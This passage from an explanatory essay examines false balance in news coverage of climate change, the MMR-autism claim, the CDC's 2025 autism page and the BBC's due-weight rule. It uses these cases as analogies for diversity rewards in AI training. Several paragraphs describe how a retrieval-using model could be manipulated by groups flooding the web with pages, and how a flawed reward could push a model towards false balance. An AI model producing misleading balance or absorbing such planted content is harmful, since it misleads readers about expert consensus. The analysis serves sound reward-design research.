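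Contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 percent more than the 17,530 in which scientists appeared. In 30 mainstream outlets, the counts were almost equal, at 2,482 for contrarians and 2,463 for scientists. But many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, and only 224 of the contrarians had published any research in the collection. Petersen and colleagues compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists and found that the scientists appeared in 38 percent more articles in the mainstream outlets.

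The way Petersen and colleagues chose the names probably made the contrarians look more visible. People get onto a list of conference speakers or a watchdog's website by speaking in public, while scientists get onto a list of the most cited by publishing papers that other scientists use. Some of the most-cited scientists may never talk to reporters. There are also far more scientists than contrarians for reporters to choose from, so even if a newspaper quoted ten scientists for every contrarian, the average contrarian might appear more often than the average scientist. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in size between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

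In an analysis of 2,256 articles from six outlets, the most common kind of appearance was a mere mention. Only about 7 percent of the articles in most of these outlets featured members of both groups, compared with 12 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*. These figures are minimums for balanced sourcing, because a story might have quoted a scientist or a contrarian who was on neither list.

Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, studied how journalists treat the contrarians they include. They analysed articles from leading outlets in Germany, India, Britain, the United States and Switzerland and surveyed the journalists who wrote them. According to McAllister and colleagues, the study found that journalists had moved from balanced reporting towards interpretation, in which they quote contrarians but add context that dismisses the quotation. Outright denial persisted in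 niches, which the study associated with right-leaning outlets, national politics and journalists who leaned towards contrarian views.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Petersen and colleagues and McAllister and colleagues comes from what they measure. Suppose a reporter writes that a senator called global warming a hoax and that nearly all climate scientists disagree. If the senator is on Petersen and colleagues' list of contrarians, the article adds one to their count of contrarian appearances. McAllister and colleagues would probably code the same article as accurate. Contrarians can therefore keep appearing often in newspapers even as false balance becomes rare.

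The sociologist Rachel Wetts took a random sample of 1,768 press releases about climate change from businesses, governments and advocacy groups, according to the abstract published by the Climate Social Science Network (2020). She then used plagiarism-detection software to find traces of them in the climate coverage of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) reports that about 14 percent of the releases that opposed climate action or denied the science got coverage, compared with about 7 percent of those that supported action. Sixteen percent of releases from business coalitions and trade associations got coverage, compared with 2.9 percent of those from organisations specialising in science and technology.

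Opponents of action had issued only about 10 percent of the press releases. If all the other releases supported action, doubling the opponents' chances of coverage would have raised their share from 10 percent of the releases sent to 18 percent of those that newspapers used. This is far from an even split, but it would raise the Hill-Shannon diversity score from 1.38 for the releases sent to 1.61 for those used, even though the newspapers had added no new view or evidence.

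Wetts's study cannot show whether false balance faded, because it pools releases from 1985 to 2013, combining the years of heavy balance with the start of the recovery. It also groups opposition to climate policy with denial of the science, the problem Fleck found in the 2004 paper. A newspaper may have good reason to report a large company's opposition to a proposed law, since it could affect whether the law passes. But that would not explain the low figure for scientific and technical organisations.

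In *Are Experts (News)Worthy?* (2020), the political scientist Eric Merkley analysed more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues on which scientists or economists largely agree. He doubted that false balance was common, because the stories typically emphasised arguments in line with the expert consensus and cited contrarian experts only occasionally. He was more troubled that few relevant stories included experts' messages about the points they agreed on, and even fewer indicated that a consensus existed. His findings combine all ten issues, so they do not contradict a high rate of false balance on climate change in the 1990s. They do suggest that a newspaper can avoid false balance and still leave its readers unaware that experts agree.

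### What readers concluded

Psychologists have tested directly whether balanced coverage misleads people, which a count of articles cannot show. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, ran three experiments in which people read contrarian views about climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, whether they read it alone or with the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference.

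When readers in these experiments estimated how far experts agree, they did not discount a dissenter who had no relevant expertise. Token dissent can therefore mislead readers about the consensus. Adding the consensus view did not cancel this effect, so a misleading claim may still do harm when the correct one appears next to it.

Imundo and Rapp also tested a possible remedy by having some participants read a weight-of-evidence statement after the other material. Such a statement tells readers how much expert support a position has. Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, reports that emphasising the consensus reduced the weight that participants gave to climate change deniers. Rapp thinks people take up the consensus view and use it when reminded of it.

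An earlier study suggests that this repair has limits. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told every participant how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. They were less able to tell issues with strong expert agreement from issues without it, so the counts apparently did not fully correct the effect of the comments.

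The studies are compatible, since a statement can reduce an effect without removing it. They also presented expert opinion differently, as Koehler's participants had to work it out from a count, while Imundo and Rapp's read a description of the consensus after the contrarian view. A cautious editor might conclude that a story should say plainly, close to the dissenting quotation, that experts agree. But both studies were experiments using short materials, and neither shows how years of newspaper reading affect beliefs.

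It is harder to establish whether false balance changed public opinion in the United States. Boykoff and Boykoff claimed that the gap between the science and popular discussion had contributed significantly to the lack of international action on warming. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, argued in a reply quoted by Fleck that surveys had repeatedly shown that Americans accepted the science, so efforts to persuade them were "pretty much wasted on the convinced". A commenter on Fleck's blog answered with a Fox News poll in which 59 percent of Americans said that human activity had influenced the climate. The 59 percent comprised 35 percent who named human behaviour as the cause and 24 percent who named a combination of human and natural causes.

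A majority accepted some human influence, but four in ten did not say so. The poll asked people what they themselves believed about the climate, whereas balanced coverage mainly misrepresents what experts believe. Someone can accept that the planet is warming and still think scientists are divided about why. Pielke's evidence weakens the claim that newspapers had turned the public against the science, but it doesn't show that readers knew how strongly scientists agreed.

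Party politics may explain more of the public's doubts. In his dissertation, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley analysed over 26,000 news stories and found that scepticism about climate change, and the divide between Republican and Democratic supporters, rose and fell with the frequency of cues from party leaders in the news. The association held after he controlled for other factors, though a correlation over time cannot prove that the cues caused the doubts. The two explanations also partly overlap, because a reporter who needs a second side will often call a politician, and the balanced story then carries a party cue.

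### From a newsroom norm to a training target

The Hill-Shannon formula, applied to the four categories in the table, gives a diversity score of 2.84 for 1988–2002 and 1.49 for 2005–2019. The newspapers' score fell by almost half while their coverage became more accurate. Someone watching only the score might have concluded that the press was suffering from knowledge collapse and asked editors to bring back the missing positions.

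Model developers may like diversity scores, as reporters liked balance, because they can assess a text without checking which of its claims are true. They only need to count something, such as the sides quoted in a story or the clusters of claims in an answer. The experiments with readers probably apply to chatbots too, because people could misjudge expert agreement after reading two opposed answers, as they did after reading two opposed comments in a study.

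Reporters could follow the norm of balance loosely, drop it for one story or decide that its critics had a point, and they did move away from balance on climate science. A language model in training can't set aside its reward in this way. If the reward favors an even split between positions, training will keep making even splits more probable until a developer changes the reward. The decline of false balance in newspapers is therefore no reason to expect that a model would correct itself. Nor does the 53 percent figure show how much false balance a diversity reward would produce, which could be far less if the reward has a good quality gate or far more if it has none.

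In 1998 someone leaked to the press a draft proposal by representatives of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations, who had met at the Washington office of the American Petroleum Institute. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the group proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. It would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

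The planners exploited the norm, since they only needed to convince reporters that the sceptics were one side of a debate, not that they were right. A model that retrieves web pages before it answers could be exploited in a similar way. If its developers reward it for including different positions, a group that wants its position included could publish enough pages to make it look like one of the main ones.

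## Reporting the claim that vaccines cause autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism reached newspapers through a medical journal. In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. It described twelve children and suggested a link between developmental problems and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Wakefield promoted the work at a press conference and recommended separate vaccines for the three diseases instead.

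Reporters now had a doctor with a published paper on one side and health officials on the other. They also had parents who believed MMR had harmed their children. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*, a review of vaccination in England, reports that the media heavily publicised those parents' stories.

Twelve cases were weak evidence from the start. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the doctor and media critic Ben Goldacre, who objected when reporters later explained that the research had "since been debunked", because he thought it had never justified the coverage. By 2002, several larger studies had looked for the link without finding it. *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) describes a particularly large 2019 study of all children born in Denmark to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010.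 Vaccinated children had no higher risk of autism, even if they had autistic siblings.

*The Lancet* retracted part of Wakefield's paper in 2004 and the rest in 2010. The journalist Brian Deer had found that Wakefield manipulated evidence and failed to declare conflicts of interest, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off the medical register.

### British and American newspapers, 1998–2006

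Christopher Clarke, then at Cornell University, studied how leading British and American newspapers covered the claim between 1998 and 2006. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) reproduces a summary of his results by the journalist Curtis Brainard. Clarke classed 60 percent of the British articles and 49 percent of the American ones as balanced.

His category included not only articles that mentioned claims both for and against a link, but also articles that mentioned neither, such as a story about the political row that left out the science. An article that mentioned both claims might also have given one far more space. The two percentages are therefore upper limits on false balance, and we can't compare them directly with the 53 percent that Boykoff and Boykoff found for climate change.

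The remaining articles gave only one view, more often that vaccines cause autism in Britain and more often that they don't in the United States. If most of the one-sided British articles supported a link, at least a fifth of all the British articles gave readers only the false claim. About 41 percent of the American stories made at least some attempt to rebut that claim. So false balance was only part of the problem in Britain, and an editor who tried to fix it by dropping one side could have dropped the accurate one.

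*Questions of Accuracy and Balance* (2008), a conference paper on the same coverage, is about how the media can promote accuracy while acknowledging the viewpoints of different stakeholders. For example, parents had a stake in whether the health service offered separate vaccines, and a reporter could fairly give them equal space on that question, but that stake didn't make them a source of evidence about what causes autism.

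### What balanced articles did to readers

Clarke and Graham Dixon later tested balanced articles on readers. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013), they randomly assigned 327 participants to read claims both for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

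Their other experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), used the same design with 320 undergraduates and also measured their intention to vaccinate their future children. The 80 students who read the balanced article were less certain than the other groups that vaccines were safe, and less inclined to vaccinate.

As the blog post *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013) points out, the balanced article reduced confidence in vaccines more than the article that gave only the claims for a link. This is surprising, because the balanced article also contained the correct information. Dixon and Clarke suggested that the balanced format gave readers a stronger impression that experts were divided or uncertain. This is plausible, since a reader can dismiss a one-sided article as one person's opinion. But with only 80 people in each group, a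 study is likely to detect a difference only if it is nearly half a standard deviation or larger, which is a large effect for a single short article. Researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

The general result is safer to rely on, and it is a problem for a diversity score. A score that counts positions gives the balanced article two and each one-sided article one. It therefore ranks the article that made readers less sure of a fact above the article that stated the fact correctly, and it scores the correct one-sided article the same as the false one.

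### Did the coverage lower vaccination rates?

These experiments measured beliefs and intentions. A student's answer about children they may have one day is weak evidence about what parents do, so the experiments can't show that newspapers lowered vaccination rates.

The best evidence on that question comes from Wales, where the *South Wales Evening Post* ran a three-month campaign questioning MMR. Uptake fell significantly in the newspaper's distribution area compared with the local average, according to the review *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. A comparison between nearby areas is more convincing than a national trend because families in both areas heard the same national news, though the areas could have differed in other ways. More importantly, the newspaper was campaigning, so the result is evidence about hostile coverage, not false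 balance.

The review also attributes a steep rise in measles cases in 2013 to adolescents who had missed vaccination between 1998 and 2003. Many parents clearly delayed or refused vaccination, but they could have been reacting to Wakefield, to alarming headlines or to their friends. *Columbia Journalism Review* reports evidence that fear stoked by the press led some parents to delay or refuse vaccines, but adds that more than 90 percent of children in both countries still received the recommended ones.

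American researchers have even less data. Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, explain that polling on MMR safety from before and after the *Lancet* paper is lacking. They instead looked for a change in the monthly number of MMR injury claims that people submitted to a federal database, using 74,850 claims from 1990 to 2019. They also measured the tone of 674 news stories. A jump in claims after the paper appeared would suggest that people had become more worried, but it would not show that they had stopped vaccinating, since an injury claim normally follows a vaccination. It also would not separate the effect of balanced stories from that of frightening ones.

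### Weight-of-evidence reporting

The usual proposal for fixing false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, which means reporting a disagreement together with how much evidence and expert support each side has. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe it as giving each position weight equivalent to the evidence that supports it. In practice, a reporter could do it like this:

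1. Separate the factual claim from any question of value. Whether MMR causes autism is a factual question. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children depends partly on values, and both sides of that argument may deserve equal room.
2. Find out what evidence supports each answer to the factual question, including how many people the studies covered and whether other researchers got the same result.
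3. Find out what most relevant experts think, from scientific reviews and professional bodies. Calling one expert for each side won't reveal this.
4. Make the length and order of the story reflect the answers, and state how much support the dissenting claim has close to where it appears.

Take an invented story about a public meeting. In balanced form, it might read:

> Parents and doctors clashed last night over whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Jane Miller, who runs a parents' group, said her son stopped speaking weeks after his injection. Paul Shah, a paediatrician, said the vaccine does not cause autism.

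The weighted form reports the same meeting:

> A parents' group called last night for the withdrawal of the MMR vaccine, which its founder, Jane Miller, blames for her son's autism. Researchers have looked for a link for more than 25 years and have not found one. A study of all children born in Denmark to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010 found no higher risk of autism among those who had the vaccine. The 1998 paper that started the alarm described twelve children, and the journal has retracted it. Miller said that her son stopped speaking weeks after his injection. Signs of autism often appear at about the age when children receive MMR, so some families will see one follow the other by coincidence.

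The second version still reports the dispute, and it gives Miller more room than the first. It also gives readers a way to judge her claim. But it takes longer to write, which is a serious drawback for a reporter who has an hour to file.

This change can raise or lower a diversity score, depending on what the score counts. If we sort the sentences by the side they support, the balanced version has one sentence for each side and a Hill-Shannon score of 2. The weighted version has two sentences for the link and four against it, so its score falls to 1.89. If we count distinct claims instead, the weighted version scores higher, because it gives several pieces of evidence where the balanced version only denies the link.

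Schmid and colleagues describe two ways to apply the method to a live discussion. A broadcaster can invite more people who accept the scientific consensus than people who deny it, or warn the audience beforehand about the effect of false balance. Changing an even split to three guests against one lowers the Hill-Shannon score from 2 to 1.75. The denier still makes up a quarter of the panel, which greatly overstates the support for a claim that almost no experts accept. A warning leaves the score at 2 even if it helps the audience understand the discussion better, because the score counts only the guests' positions.

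The experimental evidence for the method is encouraging but incomplete. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a randomised experiment whose main result is in its title. But a weighted story has to include the dissenting claim as well as the consensus. Experiments by Imundo and Rapp and by Koehler together suggest that information about expert support can weaken the effect of a dissenting view without removing it, so a reader may still remember Miller's son and forget the Danish study.

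The method also requires a reporter to know what the experts think. Until recently, an American reporter could have checked a government website.

### The CDC changes its page

In the December 2024 version of its web page *Autism and Vaccines*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stated that researchers had found no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025. CNN's Asuka Koda reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, had directed the change. In the new version, the CDC said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" had no basis in evidence, because studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that vaccines given to infants cause autism.

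The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed on the page, but with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. KFF Health News reports that the chair, Bill Cassidy, a physician, provided a crucial vote for Kennedy's confirmation after saying he had secured a promise that such statements would remain. The heading stated the view of nearly all scientists but resembled token dissent, and a program counting positions would have counted it as one of two on the page.

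The CDC's argument is narrower than its opening lines suggest. For several vaccines that babies receive in their first year, it cites official reviews that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link to autism, including a 2012 review of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied some vaccines less than others, and a fair account would mention that. For MMR, the CDC concedes that the reviews found "a high strength of evidence" that there is no association, but it then disputes the studies behind those reviews.

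A shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism. Rubio reports that several experts consider "not ruled out" a rhetorical trap. Scientists can't prove that two things have no association at all, just as nobody can prove that a person is unable to fly. They can reject a hypothesis after enough good studies have failed to support it.

The CDC also holds the two sides to different standards. It discounts the MMR studies because they are retrospective and cannot prove causation, yet it treats a correlation between aluminium in vaccines and the rise in autism as a reason for further study. It mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from early exposure to aluminium in vaccines, and then picks out a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. Chance alone often produces such results when researchers compare many subgroups.

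### How scientists and the press responded

Scientists objected immediately. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told reporters that researchers in seven countries had done more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes her conclusion that there is no link. Medical, public health and autism groups made the same point in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). In December, the World Health Organization restated its position that there is no link, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026). The health department defended the change, saying it reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

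The American government also contradicted itself. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reported that the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still said on other web pages that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism.

The CDC's change of position was harder to report than the original story. A change by the national health agency is news, so reporters couldn't leave it out as they might a crank's claim. Some made the weight of evidence clear from the first sentence. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) opened by explaining that the CDC had changed its website to contradict a longtime scientific conclusion. Others wrote as though the science might have changed. Rudy's (2025) Fox News story, *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy*, described a "new stance on the potential link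 between vaccines and autism".

Improve the News' *CDC Updates Website on Vaccine-Autism Claims* used the most literal form of balance, printing two opposing narratives one after the other. One was that more than 100 peer-reviewed studies suggested a possible link and that authorities had largely ignored them. The other, labelled "pro-establishment narrative", described the research that had found no link. The label presents a conclusion drawn from millions of medical records as the viewpoint of a political camp. These few stories only illustrate the approaches. Showing how common each was would require a proper count like Clarke's.

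### What has happened since

The page became an issue again in July 2026, when the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee to lead the CDC. CBS News' *Senate committee advances Dr. Erica Schwartz to be Trump's CDC director* reports that she declined to commit to taking the page down. The health department then changed the footnote. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) reports that Cassidy called the change a "sign of good faith" and announced his support for Schwartz. Three days later, he conceded in a television interview that the revised page was not a good-faith attempt to stop spreading misinformation, according to Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026).

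Owermohle and Dillinger (2026) reported in *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC's first official director in a year* that the Senate confirmed Schwartz in August by 51 votes to 44. In early September, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still carried the main claims from November. The CDC had changed only the footnote, replacing the mention of the agreement with Cassidy with a statement that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism.

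Government policy has moved in the same direction. AP's *Kennedy tells anti-vaccine activists they have a friend in Trump's White House* (2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order in August calling for doctors to space out the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against the advice of medical groups. A judge has halted the administration's attempt to reduce the number of vaccines recommended for children. The country is having its worst year for measles since 1991. The CDC's page probably contributed little to this, because many of the people who caught measles would have been due for vaccination before November 2025.

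### Which authority should supply the answer?

Suppose a developer rewards a model for varied answers, except on settled questions, and uses the CDC's website to decide which health questions are settled. On 18 November 2025, the question of whether vaccines cause autism would have counted as settled, so varied answers to it would have earned no reward. Two days later, it would no longer have counted as settled, and the model would have received a higher diversity reward for answering yes half the time than for answering no every time.

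The people in charge of the page had changed their position in those two days, but the evidence had not changed. The official reviews that the CDC cites on infant vaccines date from 1991 to 2021, and the agency says the last of them identified no new studies.

A quality gate that compared each answer with the page would also have been unreliable, because the page contains both the statement that vaccines do not cause autism and a claim that this statement lacks evidence. The gate could approve both a correct answer and a misleading one, or reject the correct one, depending on which passage it found first.

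Developers could reduce the risk by consulting several authorities. The World Health Organization, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Academies' *Do vaccines cause autism?* (2018) all give the answer the CDC used to give. But the authorities have to be independent of each other. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration both belong to the health department that Kennedy runs, so agreement between their websites should count as one opinion. A developer who followed the majority of federal web pages in November would have got the right answer only because officials hadn't yet edited the other pages.

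Relying on several authorities also has a drawback. Official bodies are sometimes wrong, and the first one to correct a mistake will disagree with the rest. A rule that always follows the majority would treat a real correction the same as a politically motivated change. It would be better for a disagreement to trigger a review of any new evidence the dissenting body has produced. Until the review is finished, the developer could switch off the diversity reward for that question, so training pushes the model neither towards disagreement nor towards the old answer. These reviews require people with enough expertise to read the studies, and the list for a health chatbot may contain thousands of questions.

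The list also has to state each question precisely. The CDC's new footnote is correct that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and a model could reasonably give varied answers about them. But scientists can have good evidence against one proposed cause without knowing the full cause. If a developer listed "the causes of autism" as one open question, the diversity reward would encourage the vaccine claim along with the credible hypotheses, even if every authority agreed that the claim was false.

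## The BBC's rule of due weight

Whenever the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, plans a programme about science, it has to judge which questions are settled. Its rules require "due" impartiality, which does not mean equal weight for each side, but its programmes have sometimes presented a settled question as an even dispute. Like the newspaper example, this is only an analogy for AI training.

### What "due" means

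Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. In a ruling on the BBC, Ofcom (2018) explains that "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) adds that impartiality does not require dividing time equally. On major questions of public policy, broadcasters must include significant views and give them due weight.

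The current edition of the BBC's own editorial guidelines came into force on 1 September 2025 and puts impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The guidelines require journalists to make sure that "no significant strand of thought is under-represented or omitted" and to challenge contentious views while giving the speaker a fair chance to respond, according to *BBC journalists reminded to uphold impartiality by including ‘offensive views’*, an article by The Christian Institute, a campaign group.

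The BBC gave Ofcom a fuller account of due weight in science coverage. Programme-makers must make clear to the audience what is well-established fact and what is opinion. They may include minority views, but not on an equal footing with the scientific consensus. This approach is close to weight-of-evidence reporting, except that a regulator can enforce part of it.

The word "significant" is harder to apply, because a view can be significant either because the evidence supports it or because a government or millions of voters hold it. Political support of this kind can justify airtime in a debate about policy, but not in one about facts.

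People at the BBC also disagree about what weight is due. In 2025 Michael Prescott, a former adviser on its editorial standards, argued that the BBC should have matched a critical film about Donald Trump with an "equally aggressive" one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* defends the BBC executive who rejected this argument.

### The Jones review

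In 2010 the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the impartiality and accuracy of its science coverage. *Leading British scientist to scrutinize BBC's science coverage* (Dacey, 2010) described growing pressure on the BBC because climate change, genetically modified crops and stem cell research had become more politicised. To support the review, former science communication students examined about 9,000 items of news and other factual programming, according to Imperial College London's *BBC science coverage* (2011).

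Jones published his report in 2011. According to Chemistry World, he thought the BBC's output was generally of high quality. But he found that journalists sometimes applied the impartiality guidelines in an "over-rigid" way, ignoring that a story was not contentious and giving "undue attention to marginal opinion". So he was criticising how the rule was applied more than the rule itself.

Science Media Centre NZ's *Review challenges BBC on science coverage* reports two other findings that may help explain the problem: the BBC drew on a narrow range of outside sources, and its divisions had little contact with each other. A producer who knows few scientists will struggle to judge how unusual a guest's opinion is, and may simply invite someone from each side. The BBC responded by promising to appoint a science editor and set up a forum for sharing information across the corporation, which would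 at least make that judgment easier.

Progress was slow. In March 2014 Jones told a public debate that the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*). The Trust issued a later report on the subject, and Ellerton describes staff training that explained how simply including a wide range of views can produce false balance.

### Two interviews with Lord Lawson

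About six weeks before Jones made that complaint, *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, broadcast a discussion about climate change between Sir Brian Hoskins, a professor of meteorology, and Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor. Lawson chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group sceptical of climate policy.

The BBC upheld a complaint about the item, even though one guest from each side would satisfy a simple rule of balance. It found that the discussion gave the impression that the two men's views on the science had equal standing. The presenter had introduced Lawson's foundation as an "all-party think tank", which gave listeners no indication that he held a minority view.

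Lawson returned to *Today* on 10 August 2017, the day of the London premiere of a climate film by Al Gore, the former US vice-president. The programme had five interviews on climate change, including one with Gore. The producers invited Lawson to discuss the economics of renewable energy and this time did not pair him with a scientist. The BBC argued that his views on that subject were legitimate and shared by the US government.

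He soon moved on to the science. He said that all the experts agreed there had been no increase in extreme weather. He also said that, according to official figures, the average world temperature had slightly declined over the past ten years. Both claims were false. The presenter answered the second with "Well, which is an argument on both sides", and returned to solar power.

The BBC's complaints unit ruled that the interviewer should have challenged the claims. BBC News' *BBC wrong to not challenge climate sceptic Lord Lawson* reports that the corporation admitted breaching its guidelines on accuracy and impartiality. At first the unit called the claims "at the least, contestable", which treated a false statement as open to reasonable debate. One complainant considered this wording too weak. In January 2018, after Lawson's foundation had acknowledged the error, the BBC changed its finding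 to say the claims were wrong.

Two complainants then took the case to Ofcom. The regulator accepted that Lawson's statements about energy costs and subsidies were duly accurate. The BBC's environment analyst, for example, had concluded that Gore was right about subsidies worldwide and Lawson was right about Britain. But Ofcom found that the BBC had broadcast significant inaccuracies about the science without challenge, in breach of Rule 5.1 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. It was Ofcom's first finding against the BBC since it took over regulating the corporation in 2017, according to BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*.

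Ofcom concluded that the programme was not duly accurate, although the title of Prosser's (2018) legal summary, *Regulator finds BBC in breach of due impartiality rule*, describes a failure of impartiality. Rule 5.1 covers both, but the difference between them shows why adjusting the mix of guests was not enough. If we count the other four interviewees in 2017 as accepting the science, Lawson was one guest in five, compared with one in two in 2014. The Hill-Shannon diversity score for the guests' positions would have fallen from 2 to 1.65, yet the false claims were still broadcast unchallenged.

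Due weight, unlike equal time, required the BBC at least to tell listeners that Lawson's view ran counter to the weight of scientific opinion and to prepare the presenter to challenge him. The BBC objected that a "forensic examination" of the basis of every competing view would be a disservice to audiences and restrict broadcasters' freedom of speech. This is a reasonable worry about live radio, where a guest can make a false claim in five seconds that takes a minute to correct. Ofcom replied that Lawson's views were well known, so the producers could have anticipated the risk.

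The BBC corrected the claims the next day, when Peter Stott of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, appeared on the programme. But that item ran at 6.50am, while Lawson had spoken just after 8.30am. Ofcom noted that people tend to listen to *Today* at about the same time each day, so some who heard the false claims would have missed the correction. It called the timing "not ideal", but found no breach of the separate rule on correcting mistakes because the BBC had also taken other steps, such as publishing an article online.

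### The 2018 guidance

In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, emailed journalists a four-page briefing on how to report climate change and offered them an hour of training. Hickman (2018), in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*, understood the briefing to be the first formal guidance the BBC had given its staff on the topic.

The BBC's briefing *Climate Change* admits that the corporation gets its coverage of the subject wrong "too often". It says that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate", just as nobody would invite a guest to deny that Manchester United had won last Saturday's match. Programmes may still occasionally interview people who reject the basic science, if a knowledgeable presenter challenges them. They should also include sceptics in some debates, such as those about how fast the climate will change or what governments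 should do. Journalists must make clear a guest's affiliations, whether the guest speaks with scientific authority, and possibly who funds the guest's organisation.

This is more useful to a producer than a general instruction to be impartial, because it separates the settled question from the open ones. It also distinguishes the claim that climate change makes a type of flood more frequent from the claim that it caused a particular flood, which is harder to establish.

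The climate scientist Ed Hawkins welcomed the guidance when Hickman asked him to review it, but thought it could be more explicit about what counts as false balance. He also thought that the guidance, which was meant to stop journalists from understating scientific agreement, overstated it in one place. It said that most climate scientists regard two degrees of warming as the point at which warming could become irreversible, and Hawkins disagreed that there was a consensus on this.

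Journalists can also apply such guidance more strictly than its wording requires. Poynter (2020) wrote that deniers "were no longer given space" after the change in 2018, although the briefing had still allowed them to appear. A busy producer may find it easier to avoid a guest than to prepare a presenter to challenge one.

### Gerken's proposal

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken tries to reconcile two ideals that the BBC's rule combines. The first is balance, under which reporters favour neither side. The second is reliable reporting, under which they report the hypotheses with the most reliable basis and avoid those that lack one. The two conflict on settled questions, because a reporter who favours neither side will also report a hypothesis that has no reliable basis.

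Gerken thinks that always putting reliability first goes too far, because science depends on hypotheses that do not yet have a reliable basis. New ideas have no track record, and researchers often test an unlikely explanation to check the accepted one. People outside the mainstream may also notice an important possibility before they have the resources to investigate it. A ban on unproven hypotheses would prevent reporters from describing any of this.

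He therefore revises both ideals so that they no longer conflict. The revisions draw on three features of scientific justification: it is generally more reliable than the alternatives, it comes in degrees, and scientists can usually put it into words. This means a reporter can tell the audience what kind of evidence supports each hypothesis and how strong it is. The revised ideal of balance requires reporters who present opposing hypotheses to reflect these differences. The revised ideal of reliability no longer bans weaker hypotheses, but it requires reporters to favour the stronger ones by indicating the kind and strength of evidence for each.

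Gerken's proposal differs from the common practice of reporting how many experts agree, which the communication researchers Dunwoody and Kohl have suggested calling "weight of experts". Gerken would have the reporter explain, for example, that a claim rests on a randomised trial and why such trials are fairly strong evidence. He accepts that a statement of consensus can help too, but some researchers argue that audiences may hear it as a sign of partisan values. Nobody had tested his principles directly when he proposed them, and he relied on related research into how people respond to scientific explanations.

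This means an editor facing a partly open question should divide it up and describe the evidence for each part. A programme about regional rainfall could state plainly that humans are warming the planet, then explain that climate models disagree about how much rain a particular region will get. A scientist with an unusual rainfall forecast could appear in the second part without casting doubt on the first. If neither of two forecasts has much support, the presenter should tell the audience so.

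The editor still has to decide whom to invite. Under Gerken's principles, a programme on earthquakes can leave out the flat Earth, but if it mentions the idea, it must be clear about the lack of evidence. The principles apply "whenever feasible", which gives the editor a lot of discretion on a three-minute radio item. They also depend on the editor being able to find out how strong the evidence is.

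### Closing a question too early

A rule of due weight gives considerable power to editors and the experts they consult. If those experts are wrong, or more confident than their evidence justifies, the rule can exclude the people best placed to correct them. The BBC's football comparison makes this danger easy to miss, because scientific questions have no referee or final whistle to settle them.

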